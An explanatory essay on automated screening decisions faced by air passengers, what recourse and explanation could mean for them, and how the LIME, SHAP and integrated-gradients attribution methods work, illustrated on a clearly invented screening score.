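# Post-hoc explanations of automated decisions and recourse for passengers

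## What automated decisions do passengers face, and what would count as recourse?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that is wholly or largely determined by a computer system's output. Passengers face such decisions before they travel, at the airport, at the border and, in some cities, inside self-driving cars. When a decision goes against a passenger, they may ask the operator, meaning whoever runs the system, for an explanation. One kind developed in computer science is the post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that either a separate procedure produces afterward or the system itself gives in words. It might list the inputs that most influenced the output.

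Much of the research on what people can do with such explanations concerns loans, where a refused borrower can apply again later. A passenger often can't try again because the plane has left, so it is worth specifying exactly what passengers can lose and what putting it right would involve.

### The decisions

Governments screen airline bookings before departure. Airlines hand over the passenger name record (PNR), the booking data with names and payment details, and a government computer compares it with databases and with patterns that officials regard as suspicious. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection, the border agency inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), does this with its Automated Targeting System. The system's patterns are written as rules, which come from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence, according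 to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017). When a traveller's details match a rule, an officer reviews the match.

A flagged traveller can lose time and some privacy, and may miss the flight or be refused entry to the country. Some can also be arrested. *Enforcement at the Airport*, an American Civil Liberties Union guide updated in August 2026, warns noncitizens of recent reports that immigration agents use flight passenger information to find people and arrest them as they board or leave a plane.

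Learned models now work alongside the written rules. A program builds a learned model by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past examples, so nobody writes its rule. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 includes a language-processing tool that searches social media and other open sources for threats and for grounds to refuse admission. An officer checks what the tool finds, and the department says it takes no action based solely on the output. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI that year, with extensive use of face recognition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

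Travel authorisation comes earlier, and a refusal prevents the whole trip. Visitors who don't need a visa apply online for permission to travel. Under ETIAS, the EU's planned scheme, software will compare each application with databases and written risk indicators, and national officials will decide the cases it flags. Carriers will have to check for a valid authorisation before boarding, according to Slovenian Police's *A new entry requirement enters into force in 2026*. Corry (2026) reported in October, in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, that the scheme still had no confirmed launch date.

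Watchlist matching works more simply. Officials put people on a list, and software compares each traveller's name, date of birth and other identifiers with the entries. The software can match a traveller to somebody else's entry, or it can match the right person to an entry that should never have existed. Depending on the list, the result is extra searches on trip after trip or, for people on the US No Fly List, being unable to fly.

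Face matching checks identity with a camera. At US checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration photographs passengers and compares the live photo with their identification (Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*). Passengers may opt out. A learned model turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. If the match fails while an officer has the passport in hand, the passenger may lose a few minutes. A false match is worse when the software searches for one face among many stored ones, because the passenger can then come under suspicion meant for someone else.

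In an automated car, learned models do much of the perceiving and planning, and no person confirms each choice. The possible consequences for a passenger range from losing a ride to being killed.

Most airport and border systems include a human, and operators cite this in their defence. When members of the public objected that algorithms cannot make accurate security judgments, DHS replied in *Privacy Act of 1974* (2010), a rule about the targeting system's records, that the software only supports decisions and that any legal action follows from a trained officer's own examination of the person. The legal forum Just Security found the same reasoning in how DHS classifies its AI. One inventory counted 39 uses that affect safety or rights, but the department appeared to have left out many others because a person reviews the output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in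 DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. The worry is that reviewers tend to defer to the machine, which makes their review a weaker check than operators suggest.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much officers defer to automated flags, but this hardly matters when a passenger misses a flight because questioning lasted longer than boarding. The flag largely determined that outcome, even if the officer was careful and reached the right conclusion.

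### An invented screening score

The following example is invented and describes no real agency's system. A computer gives every traveller a score:

score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 10C + 30AB

A, B and C are features, the system's inputs. A is 1 if the traveller bought the ticket within a day of departure, B is 1 if they paid in cash, and C is 1 if the trip is one-way; otherwise each is 0. Everybody starts with 10 points. The last term adds 30 points only when the traveller both bought late and paid in cash, because the product AB is 0 if either is 0. A traveller whose score reaches the threshold of 60 goes to questioning.

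Our passenger has all three features, so the score is 10 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 30 = 80. The questioning turns up nothing, but the passenger misses the flight. Suppose the cash entry was an error and the passenger had paid by card. Setting B to 0 removes the 10 points for cash and the 30 points for the combination, so the correct score is 40 and the passenger should have gone straight to the gate.

Real American screening works somewhat differently. According to the 2017 DHS assessment, the targeting system scores cargo, and in some places automatically holds shipments that score above a set threshold, but it checks travellers' details against rules without scoring them. The privacy group EPIC says that another DHS program, the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, does assign "risk assessment" scores to travellers, partly from the targeting system's data (EPIC, *Automated Targeting System*, December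 2016 item). The two statements concern different systems, so both can be true. A score and a rule are also less different than they sound. In the invented formula, only travellers who bought late and paid cash can reach 60, so a rule with those two conditions would stop the same people.

Anyone can check the sum above by hand. A large model that learns its weights from past cases, however, may have millions or billions of them. Reading them tells a person almost nothing about why one traveller scored 80, so people turn to a post-hoc explanation, such as a statement that the late purchase and the cash payment contributed most. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a position page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sets a stricter standard. It argues that government systems that support consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable,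 and that many of the most popular AI designs fall short of that.

The passenger in the example is a false positive, a person whom a screening system wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold would produce more false positives, while raising it would cause the system to miss more of the people sought. Even a very accurate, unbiased system would produce many false positives, because the people sought are so rare among travellers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Europe's screening of bookings would produce 500,000 false positives a year at 99.9 per cent accuracy, or one in a thousand of some 500 million passengers. The authorities keep the real accuracy secret, so the 99.9 per cent is an assumption and the result only illustrates the scale of the problem.

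### Three complaints

A passenger who has missed a flight this way could be objecting to quite different things, and each objection calls for different information.

The data may have been wrong. If the passenger paid by card but the record lists cash, the computer calculated correctly from a false entry. It would help the passenger to see the record and reach someone who can change it. In the United States, the 2010 DHS rule lets travellers obtain their own booking data as the carrier sent it. For other information, the rule refers them to the dozens of databases that the targeting system draws on. They cannot see the risk assessment itself, and EPIC points out that they get no notice of it, because DHS exempted the system from the notification, access and amendment procedures of the Privacy Act, the US law on government records about individuals. A passenger could therefore have the booking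 record but no reason to question the word "cash" unless an explanation named the payment method.

The rule may also be unfair or irrelevant. Suppose a passenger did pay cash and the calculation is correct. The passenger may still object to cash being counted. People without bank accounts pay that way, and people travelling to a funeral buy their tickets late. To make this complaint, a passenger needs to know the rule and have evidence of whether it identifies the people it is meant to find. Just Security notes that after two decades of operation, DHS has published no empirical evaluation showing that the American system is effective, although the Government Accountability Office and the department's inspector general have urged it to measure this. DHS stated in 2010 that its rules rest on intelligence and past cases, and not on race, religion or ethnicity, but EPIC lists race and nationality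 among the personal information that goes into the risk assessments. Passengers cannot find out which description fits the rule that stopped them.

The conclusion may also be false in this person's case even though the data are right and the rule is defensible. Perhaps smuggling is more common among travellers who buy tickets late and in cash, but this one was going to a wedding. A list of features does little to help the passenger show that. They need evidence about themselves and an official willing to consider it before the gate closes.

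Operators reply to this last complaint that a flag only means a traveller deserves a closer look, so when an officer clears a flagged traveller, the system is working. That seems fair when the closer look is a two-minute conversation, but it is a poor answer when the check makes the traveller miss a flight. It also makes errors hard to identify, because almost any flag is correct if it means only "worth checking". Wernick and colleagues observe that the EU's Court of Justice, in its ruling on the European system, relied on human review to catch mistaken hits without defining a true positive.

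### What recourse can mean

Recourse is any effective way for an affected person to get a decision corrected or reversed, or to be compensated for it. It takes several forms, and a passenger can easily get one without the others.

Correction changes the record. In the example, B must change from 1 to 0 everywhere the entry is stored, which is not easy when a system like the American one keeps copies of data from many sources. Reversal changes the decision, so an officer who spots the error at the gate can let the passenger board, but not once the flight has left. A refused travel authorisation or a watchlist entry lasts longer, so reversing it months later still helps.

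A frequent flyer may care most about getting a different result next time, which can come from a corrected record, a new rule or a change in what the traveller does. Compensation covers losses that can't be undone, such as the fare, the hotel, a lost day of work or an injury from a car crash. But it may leave the false entry in place, so the same person could be stopped again. Passengers can seek some of these remedies in court. DHS said in 2010 that people may seek judicial review of most enforcement actions, including those that stem from the targeting system's results, though it is less clear whether an hour of questioning would count as an enforcement action.

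Machine-learning researchers use "recourse" more narrowly. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) defined it as the ability to "obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". In the standard example, a lender refuses a loan, and the applicant has recourse if some change to their inputs would guarantee approval. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collected several overlapping definitions and noted the parallel with legal recourse, where people or companies act to remedy legal difficulties. It proposed a common definition, under which the applicant should learn why the lender refused the loan and what to do to obtain it in the future.

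A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have produced a different output, while a recommendation tells the person what to do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that specialists often use "counterfactuals" and "algorithmic recourse" interchangeably, but *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) argues that explanation and recommendation must be kept apart because they can give significantly different answers.

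In all these versions of algorithmic recourse, the person changes while the model stays as it is. Our passenger would be advised to buy the ticket two days ahead. This would work, because with A at 0 the score is 30, even with the false cash entry still in place. But the passenger would have changed their habits because of somebody else's typing error, and would still bear the cost of the missed flight.

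The advice is also less suited to security than to lending. A borrower who follows the suggestion to earn more money may actually become more likely to repay, so the lender loses nothing by giving it. Buying a ticket earlier doesn't make a passenger any safer to fly with, and a smuggler can do it as easily as anyone else, which gives a screening agency a reason to withhold such advice.

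## How does explaining a decision differ from justifying it?

Suppose the passenger in the invented example did pay cash, so the record is right and the score of 80 is correct. The whole calculation is visible, including the 30 points for combining a late purchase with cash, and it is easy to see which features mattered. Removing either the late purchase or the cash payment would have brought the score below the threshold of 60. With a return ticket the score would have been 70, so the one-way trip did not change the outcome.

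This account fully explains how the 80 came about, but it doesn't settle whether buying late and paying cash is a good reason to question anyone. The account would be just as complete if the agency had given those 30 points for ordering a vegetarian meal and sitting by the aisle. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donor organs that weighs legitimate factors properly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People who fully understood the system would trust it less because of that penalty.

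To justify the stop, the agency would have to show that it was right, or at least permissible, which requires facts that are not in the formula. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that one in 10,000 late cash buyers is smuggling something, compared with one in 100,000 other travellers. The people stopped under the rule would then be ten times as likely to be smuggling as other travellers, but 9,999 of every 10,000 would be innocent. That might be good enough to justify a two-minute conversation. If people miss flights, the stops are much harder to defend, particularly if a bag scan would catch the same smugglers.

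### What "why was I stopped?" can mean

A passenger who asks about a decision may want to know why the model gave that output. If the model simply adds up its inputs, the sum shows why. Post-hoc explanations are meant to show the same for more complicated models.

Or the passenger may want to know why the agency built the model this way. Somebody chose the features, gave the combination 30 points and set the threshold at 60. If the combination had been worth 5 points, our passenger would have scored 55 and been let through. The threshold might be based on careful study of past cases or on how many officers were on duty.

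The passenger may also be asking why a score of 80 warrants this treatment. The same score could lead to a bag search, a short chat or an hour in a side room, and the formula doesn't determine which. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives examples from lending and policing. A lender can use a forecast of default to turn down risky applicants, or to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who will accept a higher interest rate than they should. The second use is predatory, and people can see that without examining the model. In Chicago, the police had a list of the 400 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding for the project by promising those people more social services, but only targeted them for surveillance. An explanation of how somebody got onto the list would be the same whether the city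 used it for social services or surveillance.

The most useful answer depends on who is asking. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended, while a person subject to its decisions is more likely to ask whether they were treated fairly or how to get a better result next time. The sum might fully satisfy an engineer without helping the passenger judge whether the stop was fair.

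### Rules that make sense and rules that don't

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems with learned models that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive when people can state a rule but can't make sense of why it holds. A simpler model or a good post-hoc explanation may help with inscrutability, but it won't help people make sense of a nonintuitive rule.

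Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge a model from an explanation of it, and that this sometimes works very well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone with some medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma did survive more often, but only because they came to hospital earlier and got faster treatment. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had instead associated skin cancer with a lower risk, even an expert would struggle to say whether this was an accident of the data or a real pattern. They also discuss a real finding of this kind, that employees who install a web browser that didn't come with their computer stay longer in their jobs.

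People can also accept an explanation too easily because it feels intuitive. In a well-known experiment, a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on snow in the background. The explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped, and Selbst and Barocas admit in a footnote that, while writing about the experiment, they disagreed about which animal had the snow until they looked it up.

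Passenger screening seems more exposed to this second kind of mistake, since many of the rules come from officers' experience. Late cash purchases sound suspicious, and most people can immediately explain why: the traveller wants to leave no bank record and give the authorities no time to look. That explanation may be true, but its plausibility is not evidence that late cash buyers smuggle more than anyone else.

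Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document their goals and constraints, the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. In one of their examples, a lender's model uses social media data with no obvious link to repayment, and black applicants sue because the model refuses them more often. If the engineer can only testify that "the data says so", a court that insists on intuitive rules will find against the lender. But the records might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it narrowed the racial gap. The court may still find against the lender, but it can judge the team's reasons for using the data.

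For a screening rule, the equivalent would be a file showing how often late cash buyers turned out to be smuggling and whether the agency had tried a rule that ignored cash. Selbst and Barocas write mainly about private companies, and suggest that compulsory publication is easier to accept for public agencies. Publication is awkward for screening agencies because they keep their rules secret on purpose. But their files could stay private until a court or regulator needed them, the other arrangement the article considers.

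### Is there a right to an explanation?

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) bases that right on what it calls informed self-advocacy. People have an interest in influencing the rules they live under, planning their lives to meet those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This interest matters most in institutions where some people hold power over others and nobody can realistically opt out. A border fits that description because travellers who dislike how a country screens its visitors cannot choose another authority to admit them.

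To plan, people need causal information about what tends to produce a good result. To influence a rule or contest a decision, they need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. So a good part of this right to explanation is a right to hear the decision-maker's justification.

Vredenburgh illustrates the need for explanations with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Someone with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would probably have let the matter drop, because a layperson can't tell from a bare score what it measures or how well. Vredenburgh would therefore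 also give people free experts and advocates, who would help them as a caseworker helps a benefits claimant.

The explanation doesn't need to be very detailed. In Australia, a welfare system sent many mistaken debt notices because it assumed people earned their income evenly across the year. Seasonal workers don't, so the system overestimated their earnings in lean periods. Once public campaigns had made the method widely known, people could correct mistakes without finding out exactly how the system had handled their own case.

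The case for using explanations to hold officials to account applies easily to airports, but the case for using them to help people plan is weaker there. Vredenburgh answers the worry about gaming by saying that people should learn the real causes of good outcomes, so that they change those and not just the outward signs. That suits a borrower better than an innocent traveller, who could only learn how to stop looking like a smuggler. Vredenburgh would still rule out opaque procedures in high-stakes systems that distribute harms, if people have no chance to learn how to comply. Taken literally, that rules out secret screening rules wherever a stop does serious harm. The agency can object that disclosing the rules would also help smugglers avoid being stopped.

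Two recent papers reject a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of securing what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. A false cash entry in a booking looks like one of these cases. Outsiders have no good way to find out how rare such errors are in passenger screening, so the claim that they are rare is hard to rely on there.

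Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, object that explanations are useful for self-advocacy only if they are true and somebody can check them. They argue that requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate in fields where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. Screening for smugglers is plausibly one of these fields, because smugglers change their methods. But the objection doesn't apply to complaints about data, because an agency loses no accuracy by checking an ordinary fact such as whether a passenger paid cash. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that decision-makers can owe people a full explanation on other grounds, such as legality, fairness and trust. Those grounds seem strong when the decision-maker is a government.

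MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that the public must be able to know about governing power and, if need be, challenge it, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. On this basis, an explanation would be owed to the public as a whole, even if no passenger had complained.

A decision-maker may owe a person more than a full explanation. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues for duties of consideration, which concern how the decision-maker handles evidence about a person and decides what to do with it. The failings it examines include ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence. Suppose our passenger holds out a wedding invitation and the officer refuses to look at it because the score is above 60. Giving the passenger a printout of the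 80 points would not make up for refusing to look at the invitation.

### Can justification do without explanation?

Babic and colleagues think that a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation, is what matters to people. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. This fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have been tested at his doctor's without putting anyone at risk.

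Babic and colleagues compare reviewing an automated decision to hearing an appeal. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to work out what the trial judge was thinking. In their view, post-hoc explanations are supposed to give the motivating reason for a decision but fail to, because they come from a simpler model that imitates the original. They propose that people give moral reasons for the decision, based on the fairness of the procedure, the resulting benefits and harms, or both. They cite Henin and Le Métayer (2022) among the researchers exploring how to put justifications into practice.

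An institution can find a respectable reason for almost any single decision. Suppose a different model gives everyone 10 points and adds 20 for a late purchase and 30 for one nationality, again with a threshold of 60. Late buyers of that nationality score 60, so officers question them. When one of them asks why, an official points to the late purchase, which sounds reasonable. But other late buyers score 30 and go straight to the gate. To expose the role of nationality, someone must either find out how the model calculates the score or compare many decisions.

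Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, but they treat this as an extreme exception. Hidden discrimination is similar to a bribe, since in both cases sound reasons on paper hide the real one. It is also a real concern in screening, where passengers cannot tell whether race played a part.

People often need an explanation of a decision before they can judge whether it is justified. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way to make that judgment. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, similarly says that people who can interpret a model can at least argue about whether it is acceptable to rely on the attributes that drive its results. If a decision rests on a rule about late cash purchases, the passenger has to know that before asking for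 evidence about late cash buyers.

An explanation must be accurate if a passenger is to use it to challenge a decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, warns that anyone who challenges a post-hoc explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, produced by a different system using different logic. If the explanation is a list of features, an agency could answer the passenger's objection by saying that the list was only a rough guide. Leonelli adds that such a list doesn't show whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard.

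### A double standard for machines?

People also give reasons after the fact. An officer who says "you seemed nervous" may sincerely believe it and still be wrong about what prompted the stop. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. They review evidence that much human decision-making also has serious transparency problems. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly complain that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of social and scientific policy.

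This is a good objection to replacing an opaque screening model with officers' hunches, but not a good reason for passengers to accept less from both. Vredenburgh's argument applies to officials as well as computers, and it opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the bureaucracy is entirely human. Vredenburgh also holds that algorithms should meet requirements at least as strict as those for people, and possibly stricter, partly because their decisions are less burdensome to explain.

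There are practical reasons to expect more of the computer than of an officer in some respects. An agency can run the invented formula again with B set to 0 and see what changes, but no one can repeat an officer's decision with a calmer passenger. A screening rule also applies to every booking, so a bad rule can affect far more people than a bad officer. But a passenger can tell an officer about the wedding, and the officer can ask questions. It seems reasonable to expect an exact record from the computer and a fair hearing from the officer, though neither could easily supply both.

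### What each complaint needs

An explanation helps passengers most when their data are wrong. A passenger who learns that paying cash counted toward their score, and sees a cash payment falsely entered in their record, can use a card statement to prove the score wrong under the system's own rule, without debating whether the rule is good. Selbst and Barocas note that a leading proposal for counterfactual explanations gives only one example of someone using them to contest a decision, and that example involves inaccurate or missing data.

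A passenger who objects to the rule needs evidence about the rule as a whole, which one person's case can't provide. American discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, uses statistical patterns to address a similar problem in hiring. An employer that hires people from a protected group at a much lower rate than others has to justify its procedure. Testing a screening rule this way would require data on a large number of stops, which a passenger at the gate can't collect.

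If the record is right and the rule is defensible, the passenger needs evidence about themselves. An explanation can help them choose what to show, such as a wedding invitation or a return ticket with another airline, by identifying the suspicion they have to answer, though the outcome then depends on the officer.

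## How do feature-attribution methods produce their explanations?

Readers can easily see from the invented formula that the payment method counted. A model with millions of learned weights can't be read this way, so the usual post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and list LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the influential methods. Anyone can work through all three by hand on the invented score and compare the results with the formula, which isn't possible for the models that need explaining.

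### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply near one case, so a small, readable model can imitate it there even if the imitation would fail elsewhere.

The program starts from the passenger's booking and makes many altered copies, each with some features switched off at random. It runs the original model on every copy and records the score. Each copy gets a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real booking. Finally the program fits a simple model to these results, usually a sum of a few features multiplied by numbers, and those numbers are the explanation. If f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME looks for the g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

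Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The squared term measures how far the simple model's score is from the real one, and π(z) weights each copy by its closeness, so errors on nearby copies matter most. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and can be a fixed limit on how many features the explanation may include.

Our passenger has three features, so there are only eight possible copies and the program can use them all. Suppose that switching a feature off sets it to 0 and halves the copy's weight.

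| Late purchase | Cash | One-way | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1/8 |

The best-fitting sum gives 40 points to the late purchase, 30 to the cash payment and 10 to the one-way trip, with a constant of about −3. For our passenger that adds up to about 77 instead of 80, because a plain sum can't reproduce the extra points for combining late purchase with cash. If we cut the weight to a quarter for each feature switched off, the late purchase would get 44 points and cash 34. Nothing about the passenger or the screening model determines which weighting is right.

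Developers can use such a list to find problems that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that classified online posts as Christian or atheist with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanations showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

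A LIME explanation can only use the components that its designer chose to switch on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as retro. Blanking out patches of the picture one at a time will never reveal that the reason was the colour of the whole picture. Similarly, if a screening model's decision depended on a pattern across several trips, an explanation built from the features of one booking couldn't include that pattern.

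### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the difference between the person's score and a starting score as the earnings.

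Suppose a baseline traveller bought early, paid by card and has a return ticket, so A, B and C are all 0 and the score is 10. We can change this traveller into our passenger one feature at a time. If we change the purchase time first, the late purchase adds 20 points and cash then adds 40, which is its own 10 plus the 30 for the combination. If we change the payment method first, cash adds 10 and the late purchase then adds 50. The one-way trip adds 10 whenever we add it.

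Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages over all six possible orders of the three features. Late purchase comes before cash in half of them, which gives it (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points. Cash gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25 and the one-way trip gets 10. Together they make 70, exactly the gap between 10 and 80. The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

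Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a group of other features, |S| is how many it contains, and the sum runs over every possible group, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the passenger's values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to the output when it joins S. The late purchase adds 20 when it joins the empty group (weight 1/3) or the one-way trip alone (1/6). It adds 50 when it joins cash alone (1/6) or cash and the one-way trip together (1/3). Its share is again 10 + 25 = 35.

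Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares and the starting score add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group as before, the feature's share does not fall. They wrote that Shapley values are the only shares with all three properties.

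These three properties are not quite enough to single out the Shapley values. A method that always puts the late purchase first and cash last has all three, and it gives 20 points to the late purchase, 40 to cash and 10 to the one-way trip. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses a fixed order of this kind as a counterexample. A fourth property, symmetry, rules out this method by requiring equal shares for features that add the same amount to every group. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives another counterexample and a full proof that the four properties single out the Shapley values.

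The correction matters less in practice than the meaning of v(S), which the properties leave open. A model built for three inputs won't run on two, so the program has to fill in the features outside S. It can copy them from one chosen baseline traveller, as in the example above, or average over many real travellers, known as a background dataset. Sundararajan and Najmi found that different ways of filling in the features give very different results, and concluded that this makes the claim of a unique solution meaningless.

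Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as features are added, because fifty features form more than a quadrillion groups. Lundberg and Lee showed how to get Shapley values from the kind of weighted fitting that LIME uses. In their version, Kernel SHAP, the baseline and the passenger's own booking get infinite weight, which forces the simple model to match their real scores of 10 and 80. With three features, the other six copies in the table get equal weights, and the fit gives 35, 25 and 10. With many features, the program runs the model on a sample of copies and estimates the shares.

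### Integrated gradients

Programmers can look inside a neural network and calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the passenger's own data can be used to measure each input's importance, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output.

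Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient at every point on a straight line from a baseline to the person's data. For feature i the attribution is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model, x the person's data and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the person's data. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's difference from its baseline value. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the person and for the baseline, as they do with SHAP. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps along the line, and a developer can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in outputs.

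A, B and C all equal α at each point on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The invented score's gradient for late purchase is 20 + 30B, which equals 20 + 30α on this line and averages 35. The gradient for cash is 10 + 30α, which averages 25, and the gradient for the one-way trip is always 10.

These are the same numbers as SHAP's, and Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved why in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. The two calculations always agree if a formula only adds up products of different variables, such as AB, and terms in a single variable. With other formulas, they can differ. Suppose the programmer had written 30A²B instead of 30AB. Every real traveller would get the same score as before, since 0 and 1 don't change when squared, so the Shapley values would stay at 35 and 25. Integrated gradients, however, would give 40 and 20. The difference comes entirely from points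 between the two ends of the line, which don't correspond to real travellers because a ticket is either bought late or not.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for their method from a list of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They then prove that, within a class of attribution methods, only integrated gradients satisfies each of four new sets of properties. Like SHAP's properties, these support the way the method divides a difference, but they don't determine which baseline to measure the difference from.

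### Heat maps for face matches

In a photograph the features are pixels, and a list of thousands of attributions would be too long to be useful, so programs colour the picture according to the attributions to produce a saliency map. Integrated gradients usually compares the photograph with a completely black one. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out different combinations and keeps the patches that matter most. Grad-CAM, another method on Popoola and Sheppard's list, uses one of the network's later layers and produces a coarser map.

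When a checkpoint camera compares a passenger with a stored photo, the output to explain is the similarity between the two faces. A map could show that the area around the eyes raised the similarity most. It wouldn't show what about the eyes looked alike, or whether the similarity was high enough to justify treating the two faces as the same person's. Sundararajan and colleagues tried their method on scans used to grade diabetic eye disease, and the map highlighted a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. An eye specialist can recognise a lesion and judge whether the model relied on a sensible part of the scan, but a passenger whom the software has mistaken for somebody else has no comparable feature to check for.

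The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so when the baseline is black, a black pixel gets zero attribution however much the model relies on it. In a picture of a face, black eyebrows therefore get no attribution, and dark skin gets a smaller multiplier than pale skin. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of random noise would also serve as a baseline, though they expect black to give cleaner maps.

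### Who is the passenger compared with?

A booking has no equivalent of a black image, which at least resembles an absence of information. Setting A, B and C to 0 describes a traveller who books early, pays by card and has a return ticket.

Suppose the agency compares our passenger with someone who also bought late but paid by card and has a return ticket. That traveller scores 30, so there are 50 points to explain. Both travellers bought late, so the late purchase gets nothing. Cash gets 40, because the combination now depends on cash alone, and the one-way trip gets 10. SHAP and integrated gradients again agree. The main reason given for the stop has changed from the late purchase to the cash payment, although the model and the passenger are the same.

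| What the method explains | Late purchase | Cash | One-way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score, against an early, card-paying, return traveller | 35 | 25 | 10 | 70 |
| The score, against a late, card-paying, return traveller | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| The score, against an even mix of those two | 17.5 | 32.5 | 10 | 60 |
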